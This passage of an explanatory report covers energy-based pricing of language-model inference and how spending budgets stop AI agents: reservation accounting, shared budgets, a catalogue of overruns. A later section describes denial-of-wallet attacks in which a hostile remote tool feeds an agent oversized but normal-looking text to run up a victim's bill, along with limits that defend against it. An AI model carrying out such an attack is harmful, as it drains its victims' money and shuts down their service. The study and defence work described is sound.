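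The rule for dividing a server's energy among requests can change a request's bill severalfold. Suppose that Luo and colleagues' server handles ten requests at once for ten seconds, drawing 1,375 watts and so using 13,750 joules. If the provider divides the energy equally, each request is charged for 1,375 joules. If it divides the energy by output tokens, a request that produced 500 of the 14,940 tokens is charged for 460. Neither rule is obviously wrong, since a request that produces little text may still have occupied memory throughout. The conference paper *Untangling GPU Power Consumption* notes that the difficulty of monitoring power on shared GPUs depends on the kind of cloud product a customer buys.

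The rule also determines who pays for idle hardware. If only one customer is using a machine and the provider charges them for all the energy it draws, that customer also pays for the unused capacity. A provider can instead charge an average over a longer period, which spreads the cost of quiet periods over all its customers, much as a token price does. Boettiger, who publishes energy readings for models on a computing cluster, calculates such an average by dividing total energy by total tokens over as long as 15 days, so that a few minutes at 5 tokens per second cannot outweigh hours at 3,000.

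Energy pricing changes who benefits from more efficient software. Neuralwatt says its power-management software raised output by 33% on H100 chips while lowering peak power. A provider that charges by the token would keep that gain. With a flat price per kilowatt-hour, the customer's bill per token falls by about a quarter, and the provider gains only if lower bills attract more work. A provider that cuts its servers' power draw has fewer kilowatt-hours to sell. Competition for customers may outweigh this, but the flat rate alone gives the provider little reason to save energy.

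Customers can save energy by using the cache well. Neuralwatt's *Reviewing K3, DSv4F, and GLM5.2 Models for Real-world Energy Impact* calls this the biggest factor a user can easily improve or spoil, and says plugins often spoil it by mistakenly adding text to the start of a request.

### One customer's bill

Coinerella's *Neural What?*, a blog post by a Neuralwatt customer, compares a month of energy charges with what the same use would have cost at the company's token prices. The energy bill was about $62 and the token bill would have been about $365, a saving of 82.9%. At $5 per kilowatt-hour, the customer bought about 12.5 kilowatt-hours. The table shows the four models that account for most of the spending.

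| Model | Energy bill | Token bill for the same use | Ratio | Input from cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | $30.41 | $174.13 | 5.7 | 92% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | $23.98 | $119.09 | 5.0 | 92% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | $4.67 | $24.42 | 5.2 | 1% |
| qwen3.6-35b-fast | $2.00 | $41.56 | 20.8 | 9% |

Caching does not explain the gap between Neuralwatt's two tariffs, although the blogger credits the company with caching efficiently and passing on the savings. The ratio of the two was 5.2 for a model that took 1% of its input from the cache and between 5.0 and 5.7 for models that took 92%. More likely, Neuralwatt's token prices are well above what it charges for the energy involved, either because the token prices are high or because the energy price is low for a new service. The blogger also reports strict rate limits and sometimes slow responses.

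This is one customer's report, based on one provider's meter and that provider's two price lists, so it does not show that energy billing is cheaper in general. Neuralwatt's list price for GLM-5.2, a larger Z.ai model, is $4.50 per million output tokens. At $5 per kilowatt-hour, that is the price of 3.24 joules per token, which gives a rough break-even point. Leaving input aside, energy billing is cheaper for any request that uses less than this. The busy chat server in the first table used 0.92 joules per token and the lone agent 58.4, so the cheaper tariff depends on how busy the provider keeps its machines. Customers will tend to pick the cheaper tariff for each job, so a provider that offers both will tend to receive the lower of the two payments.

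### When power limits the number of tokens

If a site has more chips than it can power, a kilowatt-hour is worth much more to its operator than the price on the electricity bill. *Position* argues that inference is moving towards this situation, and that researchers should judge systems by how many tokens they produce from limited power. It expresses the argument in a formula that it calls the Token Production Function:

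tokens per second = min(K ÷ c, P ÷ e) × U

K is the computing capacity available, in operations per second, and c is the number of operations each token needs. P is the power that reaches the computing equipment, in watts, and e is the energy per token, in joules. The smaller of K/c and P/e is the maximum number of tokens the site can produce per second. U, between 0 and 1, is the share of that maximum the site achieves after losses from queues, uneven demand and imperfect batching. *Position* gives an observed range of 0.3 to 0.7 for U.

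For example, a 100-megawatt site with the industry's average PUE of 1.56 delivers about 64 megawatts to its computers. At the 3.5 joules per token that *Position* uses for a model with 65 billion parameters, that power can produce at most about 18 million tokens per second. With U at 0.5, the site produces about 9 million. If the site had enough chips to use the power, reducing the PUE to 1.08 would raise output by 44% without extra electricity from the grid, and halving the energy per token would double it.

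To determine which limit applies, *Position* compares P ÷ K, the energy available per operation, with e ÷ c, the energy each operation needs. Power is the limit if the first is smaller, and chips are if it is larger. The result depends heavily on how K is measured. For an H100 chip at its theoretical peak, *Position* calculates that 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) are available per operation and about 9 are needed, so power appears to be the limit. It then says that a realistic K, 5 to 10 times lower, would make computing capacity the limit. This contradicts its own rule, because the available energy would rise only to between 3.5 and 7 picojoules, still below 9. The example also combines the energy use of a 65-billion-parameter model with the operation count of a model with about 200 billion parameters.

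A more basic problem is that the test always gives a tie for a single working chip if P is the power the chip actually draws and K is the work it actually does, because P ÷ K then equals e ÷ c by definition. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory also uses a lot of energy per token, which can make a memory problem look like a power shortage. The test is more useful for a whole site, if P is the power the site could deliver and K is the work all its installed chips could do with enough power.

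The evidence that power is becoming the limit is mostly indirect. *Position* cites International Energy Agency figures that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and are projected to use 945 in 2030. It also notes that new grid capacity takes 5 to 10 years to build, while developers release new models every few months. These figures make local shortages likely but do not show that a particular site has chips it cannot power. One sign of such shortages is that Neuralwatt advertises running eight GPUs on the power normally needed for six, which would be of little use to an operator with power to spare.

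*Position* limits its claims in several ways. Its formula assumes that computing capacity and power cannot substitute for each other, which is reasonable for a site's existing equipment but not for the long run, when an operator can buy more efficient chips. The formula compares token counts only at the same quality and response time. The energy figures come from studies with different equipment and workloads. Measured improvements cut energy per token about threefold, while the tenfold cut that *Position* also mentions is a projection that combines two techniques. *Position* does not claim to predict prices.

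It does suggest that efficiency may partly explain why leading Chinese models cost 5 to 10 times less per output token than comparable American ones. Electricity costs alone cannot account for that gap. At 3.5 joules per token, a PUE of 1.56 and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a million tokens use about 15 cents of electricity, whereas the difference in list price is at least $8. Even a model that used ten times as much energy would need only about $1.50 of electricity. A power shortage could still raise prices by limiting how many tokens a provider can sell, but list prices alone do not show how much of the gap comes from a shortage and how much from differences in quality, subsidies or profit margins.

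## How does a budget stop a running model?

A price discourages use but does not stop a program that nobody is watching. An agent's loop ends when the model returns a final message instead of another tool request, and nothing guarantees that it will. The agent may retry a failing test all night or keep finding more sources to read. Avilla (2026) warns in *Budgets*, a guide to Anthropic's hosted agents, that without a ceiling the customer finds out about the excess use from the invoice.

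A customer also cannot screen out endless runs in advance. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop (the halting problem). Agents are even harder to predict because the model's replies vary from run to run and depend on what the tools return. Systems that run open-ended programs therefore track how much of some resource a program uses and stop the program when it reaches its limit.

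### The gas limit on Ethereum

The Ethereum blockchain faced this problem before AI agents did. Its computers keep a shared ledger and run small programs, called contracts, that anyone can submit. An endless loop in one contract could tie up the whole network. To prevent this, the *Ethereum Whitepaper* (2014) requires every transaction to state the maximum amount of computation it may use, in units called gas. Most steps use one unit, and heavier operations use more.

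In the Ethereum whitepaper's example, a sender allows 2,000 gas at 0.001 ether (the network's currency) per unit. The network takes the full 2 ether from the sender's account before running anything. The 170-byte transaction uses 5 gas per byte, or 850 in total. The contract then uses 187, and the network refunds 0.963 ether for the 963 units left over. If the contract had run out of gas, the network would have reversed all the contract's changes and kept the full 2 ether.

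The allowance also covers any other contracts that the first one calls. A contract can pass on only part of its gas. If the called contract runs out, the network reverses that contract's changes, but the caller can carry on and loses at most the gas it passed on.

Even without loops, a program can run for far too long. The Ethereum whitepaper describes a chain of 51 contracts in which each one calls the next twice, so the last one runs 2^50 times, or about a million billion. The number of agents grows in the same way when each agent starts two sub-agents. Ethereum has since capped the gas limit that senders can set, at 16,777,216 gas per transaction, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka Mainnet Announcement* (2025).

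AI budgets lack two advantages of Ethereum's gas. Ethereum's rules fix the cost of each step, so the network can subtract it as the program runs. The cost of a model call depends on how the provider counts the input and how much the model writes, so the customer learns it only afterwards (Khan, 2026, *Token Budgets*). Ethereum can also reverse what a halted contract did, because the changes are entries in its own ledger, whereas an agent that runs out of budget cannot take back an email it has already sent.

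### Where the limits sit

Several limits can apply to the same agent, and each leaves the work in a different state. The limits in the table are all enforced, unlike an advisory budget, where the model is only told how much it may use.

| Limit | What it caps | Who enforces it | What remains when it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit | Tokens in one response | Provider | A response cut off partway, which the customer pays for |
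| Turn limit | Rounds of the agent loop | Agent software | The conversation and files, at whatever stage the work has reached |
| Rate limit | Use per minute, hour or week | Provider | A refused call, which the software can send again later |
| Session budget | Money, tokens or working time in one session | Agent platform or software | A paused or a finished session, depending on the product |
| Account spending limit | The customer's monthly bill | Provider | Every agent on the account stuck without a model |

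An answer cut off by an output limit is often useless. Bhadra (2026), in *GateTruth*, tested seven models on 60 hardware-design tasks with a limit of 4,096 output tokens. Three of the models used up the limit and returned no usable code on as many as 22 tasks. When Bhadra repeated the test eight days later with a limit of 16,384, one model rose from fifth place to first, while models that had never reached the old limit barely changed. The higher limit is the most likely cause, but Bhadra does not call this a controlled experiment. The providers may have updated the models between the tests, and Bhadra had also improved the program that reads the responses.

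A turn limit stops the loop, but it is a poor substitute for a spending cap because later turns resend a longer history and usually cost more than early ones. Khan ran an agent stuck in a retry loop under three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and limited the number of steps or turns in each. All three exceeded a two-cent cap in every one of 30 runs. In a test with cheaper models and a cap of about half a cent, spending under such limits exceeded the cap by up to 1,395%.

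A rate limit slows an agent without ending its run. Agent software commonly waits and retries, so a faulty loop resumes as soon as the allowance refills.

Account spending limits, by contrast, cannot be bypassed by code on the customer's side, which Khan notes makes them stronger than any limit the customer can write. But they cannot divide a budget among the agents in one session or add up spending with several providers. When one faulty agent uses up the account's limit, the other agents stop too, possibly in the middle of a task. Some payment services limit each agent separately by refusing its requests once its own prepaid wallet is empty. Khan recommends a provider limit on the whole account and a separate budget for each agent or session within it.

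### Checking after a call and reserving before it

The simplest session budget adds up the usage of each call when it returns and blocks further calls once the total reaches the cap. The last call starts while the total is still below the cap, so the overshoot is less than that call's usage. With agents, that call tends to be among the largest of the run, because its prompt contains the whole history.

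Software could in principle cut a response off at the token that crosses the cap. Docker's agent software checks only between turns, to keep the check out of the code that streams the model's text, according to its *Budget* documentation. Cutting a response off midway would also often leave the customer with an unusable fragment, as Bhadra's test shows.

Reservation avoids the overshoot by counting a call's cost before making it. The software estimates the most the call could cost and allows it only if

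spent + reserved + estimate ≤ cap

"Reserved" is the total set aside for calls that have started but not yet returned. If a new call fits within the remaining budget, the software adds the call's estimated usage to this total. When the call returns, the software removes the reservation and adds the actual usage to the amount spent.

Suppose a session has a cap of $1.00, has spent $0.70 and has reserved $0.15 for a call in progress. A new call estimated at $0.20 would bring the total to $1.05, so the software refuses it. If the earlier call then costs only $0.05, spending rises to $0.75, and the software can allow the new call because the total would be $0.95. After a refusal, the agent may therefore only need to wait.

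Khan compared the two methods on the same retry loop. Two tools that track dollars but check after each call exceeded the two-cent cap in all 30 runs, while reservation never did. Khan had turned off most of the randomness in the model's output, so the 30 runs were close to one run repeated. Stronger evidence comes from 160 further runs at four levels of randomness, in which reservation never exceeded the cap or refused a call it should have allowed.

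The software also has to decide how much to charge to the budget when a call fails. If the connection drops after the agent sends a request, the customer may not know whether the provider processed it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, releases the reservation only if the call certainly never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the full reserved amount. Khan's software charges the full amount for any failed call. Both rules can overstate spending, which leaves some of the budget unused but keeps the agent within its cap.

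### Several workers on one budget

Agents often hand parts of a task to sub-agents that run in parallel. If k sub-agents share a budget and each checks the remaining amount before a call without reserving any of it, all k checks can pass at once, and the overshoot can approach the cost of k calls. With 50 sub-agents making calls that cost $0.40 each, spending on a $10 budget could reach nearly $30.

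Reservation prevents this only if checking the total and setting aside the amount needed happen in a single step, so that no other worker can act in between. *Agent libOS* also has an advance check that rejects a call too big for the budget but sets nothing aside. Two workers can both pass this check when the budget has room for only one of their calls.

Khan tested three workers that each made one call to an Anthropic model. A call cost $0.00023, and the software's estimate was $0.00031.

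| How the workers shared the budget | Cap | Calls allowed | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared total, checked without reserving | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
| Shared total, reserved one worker at a time | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
| Budget split equally in advance | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Budget split equally in advance | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 |

The unsynchronised workers overspent in every run. The more careful arrangements stayed within the cap, but two of them got little done. When the workers shared 60 units, a second reservation would have brought the reserved total to 62, so only one worker made its call. That call used 23 units, which left enough for a second worker to try again, but the test did not include retries. When Khan split the 60 units three ways, each worker had 20, less than the estimate for a single call, so none ran.

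Splitting a budget protects each worker's share, but other workers can't use what is left over. A shared budget wastes less, but one worker can use it all. Docker chose shared budgets, in which all agents assigned to a named budget spend from the same total, because separate allowances would let a run multiply its cap by starting more sub-agents. Twenty sub-agents with $0.50 each could spend $10. Users who want separate budgets can create them under different names, and a ceiling for the whole run still applies. *Agent libOS* charges each agent's use to its own budget and to the budget of every agent above it in the chain that started it, so a sub-agent can have its own limit without adding to the total.

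All this depends on programmers remembering to use the reservation step everywhere. Khan's *token-budgets*, a Rust library, prevents code with some of these mistakes from compiling. The Rust compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value, and programmers can define values that no code can copy. Khan's library defines budgets this way. Spending from a budget uses it up and returns a new budget with the remainder, plus a receipt for reclaiming any unused part of the reservation. Splitting a budget uses it up and returns two smaller ones.

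To test the library, Khan wrote nine small programs that each break one of its rules, for example by copying a budget or spending it twice. The compiler rejected all nine, each for the expected reason. Khan also translated the faulty three-worker program into Rust in three ways: giving two workers the same budget, copying the budget, and using the original after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three.

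These tests cover the bookkeeping, but the dollar cap still depends on ordinary arithmetic while the program runs and on the estimate being high enough. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same estimate kept to the cap just as well. The library also works only within one running program, so a company that spreads its agents over many servers needs a shared service to track the total. None of the frameworks Khan surveyed for a catalogue of budget overruns is written in Rust.

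Khan also added the library to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, with a cap of five cents. A single agent with 40 tasks completed 22 and had 18 refused. It spent 4.04 cents, compared with the 7.3 cents Khan projected without a cap. Four sub-agents sharing the same cap spent 4.00 cents in total, but one made 11 calls and another only two, because the shared budget was first come, first served. In both runs about a fifth of the budget went unused.

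### The cost of a cautious estimate

Some reserved money goes unused because each reservation must cover the most a call could cost. To calculate that amount, the software needs upper bounds on the call's input and output tokens.

Counting input is hard because the provider divides the text into tokens by its own method. Khan's default method estimates the count from the length of the request in bytes and doubles it for Anthropic's models. The doubling leaves little margin for requests with complicated tool descriptions, where the undoubled estimate was too low by a factor of up to 1.88. For output, the software assumes that the model will write up to the output limit, which most answers do not reach.

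Across 5,190 calls, the default method reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5 times. A version that adjusts to past calls lowered the median to 2.1. Calculating the exact token count for each call lowered the median to nearly 1 but added one to two seconds before every call, a noticeable delay for an agent that makes hundreds of calls.

Suppose every call costs $0.10 and the cap is $1.00. Software that reserves six times the cost needs $0.60 free before each call, so it stops after five calls with half the budget unspent. If it reserves 2.1 times the cost, it allows eight calls, and at 1.1 times it allows nine. The unspent part is always smaller than the amount reserved for one call, so it matters less as the budget grows. But a budget smaller than that amount allows no calls. Khan found that reservation refused all 30 runs at one such cap, while software that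 checked afterwards ran and overspent every time.

Caching makes software more likely to overestimate a prompt's cost. If input costs $5 per million tokens and cached input costs a tenth of that, a 100,000-token prompt with 95,000 tokens in the cache costs about $0.07. Software designed to avoid overspending still has to reserve $0.50, because the server may have discarded the cached text.

Hidden reasoning tokens can instead make an estimate too low. Reservation relies on the output limit to cap what the provider can bill. Khan says this doesn't work for reasoning models, because providers bill for reasoning that the limit does not cover, and that first attempts to allow for it have been wrong by a factor of ten. On services where the output limit includes reasoning, a reservation for the full limit still holds. An estimate based on the length of visible answers is too low in both cases,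 and would be about seven times too low for the sample OpenAI request described earlier. For reasoning models, Khan recommends using the provider's own controls on reasoning as the main limit and reservation as a backup.

### Pausing a session or ending it

Avilla's guide, published in July 2026, describes an Anthropic session that reached its budget. Avilla asked an agent for a report on the market for software-monitoring tools, let it search the web without limit, and set a cap of $0.10. The agent made 11 tool calls in about 14 seconds of working time before the platform stopped it at $0.12. The platform checks the total cost between requests to the model, so the request that crossed the cap ran to completion. The overshoot was two cents, which would be trivial on a $5 cap.

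The session's record listed only 471 input and 606 output tokens, far too few to cost $0.12. Most of the money presumably went on text that the platform wrote to or read from the cache, and Anthropic lists those tokens separately. Someone watching only the two main token counts would not have known that the session was close to its cap.

The platform paused the session and kept its files, conversation and tool state. When Avilla tried to lower the cap to one cent, the platform rejected the change because a cap has to stay above what the session has already spent. Avilla then raised it to $5.00. The agent resumed without further instructions, made dozens more searches and finished the report at a total cost of $1.83. The original cap would have paid for about 5% of the job, but because the session paused, Avilla did not have to pay for that part twice.

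The budget covers the cost of model tokens in the main agent and all its sub-agents. It calculates that cost at Anthropic's public list prices, so a customer with a discount reaches the cap before their actual bill reaches that amount. A customer can add a budget only when creating a session, and cannot restore one after removing it. Anthropic can notify a supervising program when a session pauses, and that program may decide whether to raise the cap, though the cap no longer limits spending if the program always raises it.

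Docker's budgets can limit money, total input and output tokens, and working time, and the run ends when any one of them runs out. Docker offers to continue when an agent reaches its turn limit, but not when it exhausts a budget. The user has to edit the configuration file to raise a budget, because Docker reasons that a limit set deliberately should be changed deliberately. In Docker's example, a run with a budget of $0.0300 stops at $0.0312, and the message includes the name of the setting to change.

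Each of Docker's caps covers a gap in the others. The money cap does not cover models for which the software has no price, such as one running on the user's own machine, so only the token and time caps can stop them. The time cap counts only the agents' working time, so leaving a session open over lunch does not use it up. But it does not interrupt a command that has already started, however long the command runs. The token cap can run out surprisingly early, because every call counts the whole history again. The agent described earlier, which starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per round, would pass a cap of 100,000 tokens on its eighth call if cached input counts in full.

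Pausing a run makes sense when someone is available to decide whether the work is worth finishing. Ending it is safer if nobody is available, since a stuck agent then cannot resume by itself. Neither approach undoes what the agent has already done. An agent halted while moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both and others in neither. A developer can reduce this risk by having the agent work on a copy, or by reserving enough of the budget for it to reach a safe stopping point.

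### How long a budget will last

Runway is the time left before a budget runs out at the current rate of spending:

runway = (cap − spent) ÷ burn rate

With $18 left and spending of $6 an hour, the runway is 3 hours. If spending grows, the money runs out sooner. At a growth rate of 20% an hour, the runway is

ln(1 + 0.182 × 3) ÷ 0.182 ≈ 2.4 hours

where 0.182 is the natural logarithm of 1.2 and 3 is the runway at constant spending. Growth is common in agents, because a longer history makes each call cost more and because an agent may start sub-agents.

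When a session has several caps, it stops at the first one it reaches. Docker displays use against each cap while an agent works. In its sample display, a run has used $0.12 of $0.50, 12,300 of 100,000 tokens, and 2 minutes and 14 seconds of its 10 minutes. At that pace, the money would last another 7.1 minutes, the time 7.8 and the tokens 15.9, so the money cap would end the run.

An alert based on runway, the time the remaining budget will last at the current rate of spending, gives more reliable warning than one based on the share of the budget used. Suppose a company caps an agent's spending at $100 and sends an alert when 80% is gone. If the agent spends $6 an hour, the remaining $20 lasts 3 hours and 20 minutes, enough time for someone to check on it. If the agent started nine sub-agents early in the run, each spending at the same rate, the total is $60 an hour and the $20 lasts 20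 minutes. In that case, an alert set for one hour of runway would have gone off when $60 was left.

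## What goes wrong when budgets are missing, leaky or attacked?

Some software for building agents has no overall spending cap, and some has a cap that agents can exceed. Khan, who ran the reservation tests described above, also catalogued public reports of the resulting overspending, in which ordinary faults ran up the bill. Security researchers have since shown that an outsider can drive up the bill on purpose, and that a budget that limits the damage can let the attacker shut the agent down.

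### Khan's catalogue

Khan drew the reports from GitHub, where developers publish software and users report problems as "issues". The search covered 21 established agent projects that either offered a budget setting or had an issue about overspending. Khan searched their issues for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Each of the 110 reports a loss, describes a specific cause, or contains a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem.

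Khan classes 63 of the 110 cases as confirmed overruns reported by users. Another 28 are gaps that the projects' maintainers acknowledged, 14 are requests for a budget feature, and 5 are borderline. A user of a program called Danswer reported the largest loss, about $2,150. One user of Claude Code spent $235 in four days because of a fault in how the agent shortened its history.

Khan also sorted all 110 issues by the mechanism behind them.

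| Mechanism | Issues | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that the software hides or misreports | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No working overall budget | 12 | 6 |
| Fan-out to sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings that the software silently drops | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate the input | 6 | 2 |

These counts include feature requests and acknowledged gaps, so the 27 retry-loop issues are not 27 separate overruns. The labels are also uncertain, because two people who sorted the issues independently agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, another passage in Khan's paper says that nobody repeated the sorting. Some issues also fit several mechanisms. In one, the software ignored a user's setting to turn off retries,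 which is both a retry problem and a dropped setting.

Agreement was much higher, at 0.837, on a simpler set of labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement or feature request. But Khan describes the 63 confirmed overruns as a separate editorial grouping, so that figure does not follow directly from those labels.

The catalogue cannot show how common overruns are, and Khan, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, does not claim that it can. Khan chose projects partly because they had these problems, and included no closed products. As a check, Khan looked at 20 agent projects ranked by popularity, without first searching for budget problems, and found likely cases in 12. Only one person classified those cases, after reading the full discussion for fewer than half of them. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the same kinds of overrun recur in software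 built by unrelated teams.

### How the spending builds up

A retry loop starts when a tool fails, for example because a web page has moved. The software adds the error message to the history, the model requests the same tool again, perhaps with a small change, and the tool fails again. Unless the software counts failures and breaks the loop, this continues until the tool works, the model stops retrying or an outside limit ends the run.

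Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of 20,000 tokens and each failure adds 1,000. After 100 failed attempts, it has sent 6.95 million input tokens without completing the task. At $5 per million, that costs about $35, or about $4 if the cache works perfectly.

Growing context can be expensive even when every step succeeds. If a tool returns a 50,000-token document and the agent makes 40 more calls, the document alone adds 2 million tokens to the bill, although the agent may have needed only one paragraph. Khan found this growth in three places. Some automatic prompt-writing programs put training data into prompts before the agent starts. Some agents keep every result while they run, and in the Mastra framework, a token limit failed to take effect on each round of the loop. Context also grew in monitoring software, where a model that Mastra used to observe an agent received up to 2 million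 tokens in a single call.

Cutting the history short is risky too. A maintainer of smolagents, another framework, said the team had decided against it because it would cause errors that nobody would notice.

In a fan-out, a coordinating agent divides a task among sub-agents. Each sub-agent receives its own instructions, runs its own loop and returns a result, which the coordinator adds to its history. If the coordinator uses 200,000 tokens and each of eight sub-agents uses 500,000, the total is 4.2 million tokens, and someone monitoring only the coordinator sees less than 5% of them.

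Parallel workers that check a shared budget without reserving money can overspend it, but the fault may stay hidden. In Khan's three-worker test, the faulty code overspent only when the cap was below the combined cost of the three calls. A developer who tests with a generous budget would miss the fault until someone lowered the cap or added workers.

Maintainers fixed several of these bugs within a day or two. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user paid for it, but a catalogue built largely from users' complaints would be unlikely to include such cases.

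### Denial-of-wallet attacks

In a denial-of-wallet attack, an outsider makes a victim's system do expensive work that the victim has to pay for. Researchers first used the term for cloud services that charge by use. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies how such an attack can reach an agent through one of its tools.

In one attack scenario, the attacker controls a remote tool that the agent already has permission to use, such as a document search service. The attacker needs no password and no access to the victim's computers. The tool returns much more text than the task requires, in a form that looks like a normal answer. The agent software keeps that text in the history, and the victim pays for it again on every later call. A filter that looks for forbidden or malformed content may not flag the text.

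Zhang and colleagues tested six attack variants on six families of models, using their own accounts and tools. The variants raised costs by enlarging the history, making the model write more, or prolonging the loop. Across 243 runs, including ordinary ones for comparison, the most extreme attack made the agent process 14,293 times as many input tokens over the session as in its first call. That ratio exaggerates the harm, because the sessions opened with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens, and ordinary sessions also reached ratios of up to 209.

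The 69 attacked sessions to which a list price applied cost a median of $0.72 and at most $3.40. The nine ordinary sessions cost a median of $0.014 and at most $0.025. One attacked session therefore costs the victim little, and the total damage depends on how many sessions the attack reaches.

Much of the extra cost comes from keeping the agent running. When Zhang and colleagues compared sessions that all lasted four rounds, the attacked ones cost between 12% less and 31% more than ordinary ones. Some models ended the session early on their own, but the same attack on the same model could vary widely in cost between runs, so a customer cannot rely on the model to stop.

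The researchers also tested ways for agent software to handle old tool results. Keeping the results in full cost 21% to 36% more than deleting them or replacing them with short summaries that the software wrote using fixed rules, without calling a model. On tasks that needed earlier results, agents whose results were deleted succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts with each of two providers. Agents given summaries succeeded in 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. This supports the smolagents team's worry about cutting history short, but also shows that software can save money without losing the facts an agent needs.

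### Limits on a running session

Zhang and colleagues combined four limits that the agent software checks before each call to the model. The table shows the middle of three settings and how each limit affected legitimate work.

| Limit | Middle setting | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens per call, 50,000 per session | A 20,000-token ceiling stopped none of 1,050 ordinary runs |
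| Growth since the last call | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt | Stopped 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs |
| Rounds | 5 tool rounds in a row, 15 calls in total | Stopped all 60 long tasks at the sixth round |
| Spending | $0.10 per session | Stopped 7 of the 60 long tasks once the round limit was looser |

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against all three settings, and the limits stopped every one. The growth limit usually acted first. In a sample of one attack per variant, five cost 1 to 2 cents before they ended, and the sixth cost about 13 cents. Because recorded attacks cannot adapt to a defence, the researchers also wrote seven sequences to test individual limits, including some that stayed below the growth limit. None cost more than 10.5 cents. The limits stopped 23 of 25 live attacks, and the provider's own limit on request size blocked the other two.

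A round limit low enough to interrupt an attack also interrupts an agent that needs eight to twelve steps to do its job. Zhang and colleagues therefore applied the round limit only when the history was growing abnormally. Together with the other limits, this rule stopped all 41 recorded attacks and none of the 60 long tasks.

In one experiment, an agent started with $0.10, and its budget rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 as a separate program confirmed that the agent had reached set milestones. Claims by the model or a tool did not count. With this rule, one model completed 22 of 24 long tasks, compared with 13 of 24 under a fixed $0.10 cap, which interrupted nine tasks. Average spending rose by about 14%, but the cost per completed task fell from about $0.18 to $0.12.

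The researchers did not test a fixed cap of $0.16, so the comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from checking progress and how much from the larger budget. In eight of the nine tasks that only the progress rule completed, the fixed-cap run went first, when less of the text was in the provider's cache. The test included no attacks, but it does show that a cap chosen to limit attacks can stop a lot of legitimate work from being finished.

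Few public tools include limits of this kind. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 repositories of software built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and found signs of at least one of the four limits in 71. But the scan covered the tools and the connections to them, and they argue that the limits belong in the agent software, so it is weak evidence about how many agents lack protection. They have not released their code or data, to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot yet check the results.

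Security guidance now gives the risk more weight. In August, OWASP (2026), which publishes lists of software security risks, released a new edition of its top ten for applications built on language models, in which "unbounded consumption" rose from tenth place to sixth. According to the security company Invicti's account of the list, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry used to focus on denial of service, in which an attacker makes a system unavailable, but now focuses on the difference between the attacker's cost, which can be almost nothing, and the victim's.

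OWASP warns that counting requests is no longer enough, because a single request can cause a lot of computation. It calls for token-aware controls, spending caps and automatic cut-offs for individual agents. The ranking gives three-quarters of its weight to a practitioner vote and a quarter to incident data, so the rise to sixth place may reflect expert opinion more than an increase in attacks.

### How a cap can cause an outage

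Without a hard cap, an attack can run up a large bill. A cap limits that cost, but once the attacker has used up the budget, the agent stops for everyone who depends on it.

Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 ordinary sessions a day at 1.4 cents each, the median in Zhang and colleagues' tests. That comes to $140, and the company sets a daily cap of $500, more than three times as much. At the median attack cost of 72 cents, about 500 attacked sessions, or one session in 21, would use up the remaining $360. The agent would then refuse customers for the rest of the day.

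Limits on each session make this much harder. If each session stops at $0.10, the attacker needs about 3,600 sessions to spend the same $360. If the growth limit stops most attacks after 2 cents, as in the replays, the attacker needs about 18,000. These limits protect the shared budget, but a session that reaches one still ends without an answer. If the attack comes through a tool that every customer's agent uses, every session may fail while most of the daily budget remains unspent. The company then has to find and disconnect the tool, which requires records of how much text each tool adds to the history.

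A company can give each customer, task or department its own budget, so that exhausting one stops only part of the service. Providers offer some help with this, such as the spending limits Anthropic lets a business set for each workspace in its account. But the separate budgets can be too small to be useful. When Khan divided a budget three ways, each worker had too little for a single call. Separate budgets for each customer also do little against an attacker who can open many accounts.

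Zhang and colleagues suggest arranging limits in layers. The provider sets a ceiling for the account, the company divides it among its applications, and users can set lower limits on their own tasks. The tightest limit applies, and nobody can raise a limit set at a higher level.

Alerts can give staff time to act before spending reaches the cap. In the example above, 1,000 attacked sessions an hour would use up the full $500 in about 42 minutes, so an alert set to go off when the remaining money would last one hour at the current rate would go off almost at once. At 100 attacked sessions an hour, the money would last about six and a half hours, and the alert would come about an hour before it ran out. The alert is useful only if someone on duty can find the source and block it. A company could also have the software switch to a cheaper model when the alert goes off, which would keep the service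 running longer at lower quality.

Reserved capacity protects the work that matters most. A bank might set aside $60 of a $500 daily budget for customers reporting stolen cards and let other requests share the remaining $440. The reserve works only if an attacker cannot spend it. If the agent decides which requests are urgent by reading them, an attacker can write one that sounds urgent, so it is safer to reserve the money for a separate, authenticated channel. An unspent reserve lowers the limit for everything else. It costs nothing when the provider bills after use, but with a prepaid account the money goes unused.

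### What an abrupt halt damages

The most direct loss is unfinished work. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the fixed cap interrupted nine tasks after each had used roughly its full ten cents, and none produced a complete answer. Restarting them under the same cap could easily end the same way.

Halting an agent does more harm when it has been changing things outside the conversation. If an agent sending 100 invoices reaches its budget limit after the 40th, the last 60 go unsent. If an operator then restarts it without a record of what it has done, it may send the first 40 again. Similarly, an agent that rents a cloud server for a test and halts before shutting it down leaves the company paying for the server, even though the agent stayed within its token budget.

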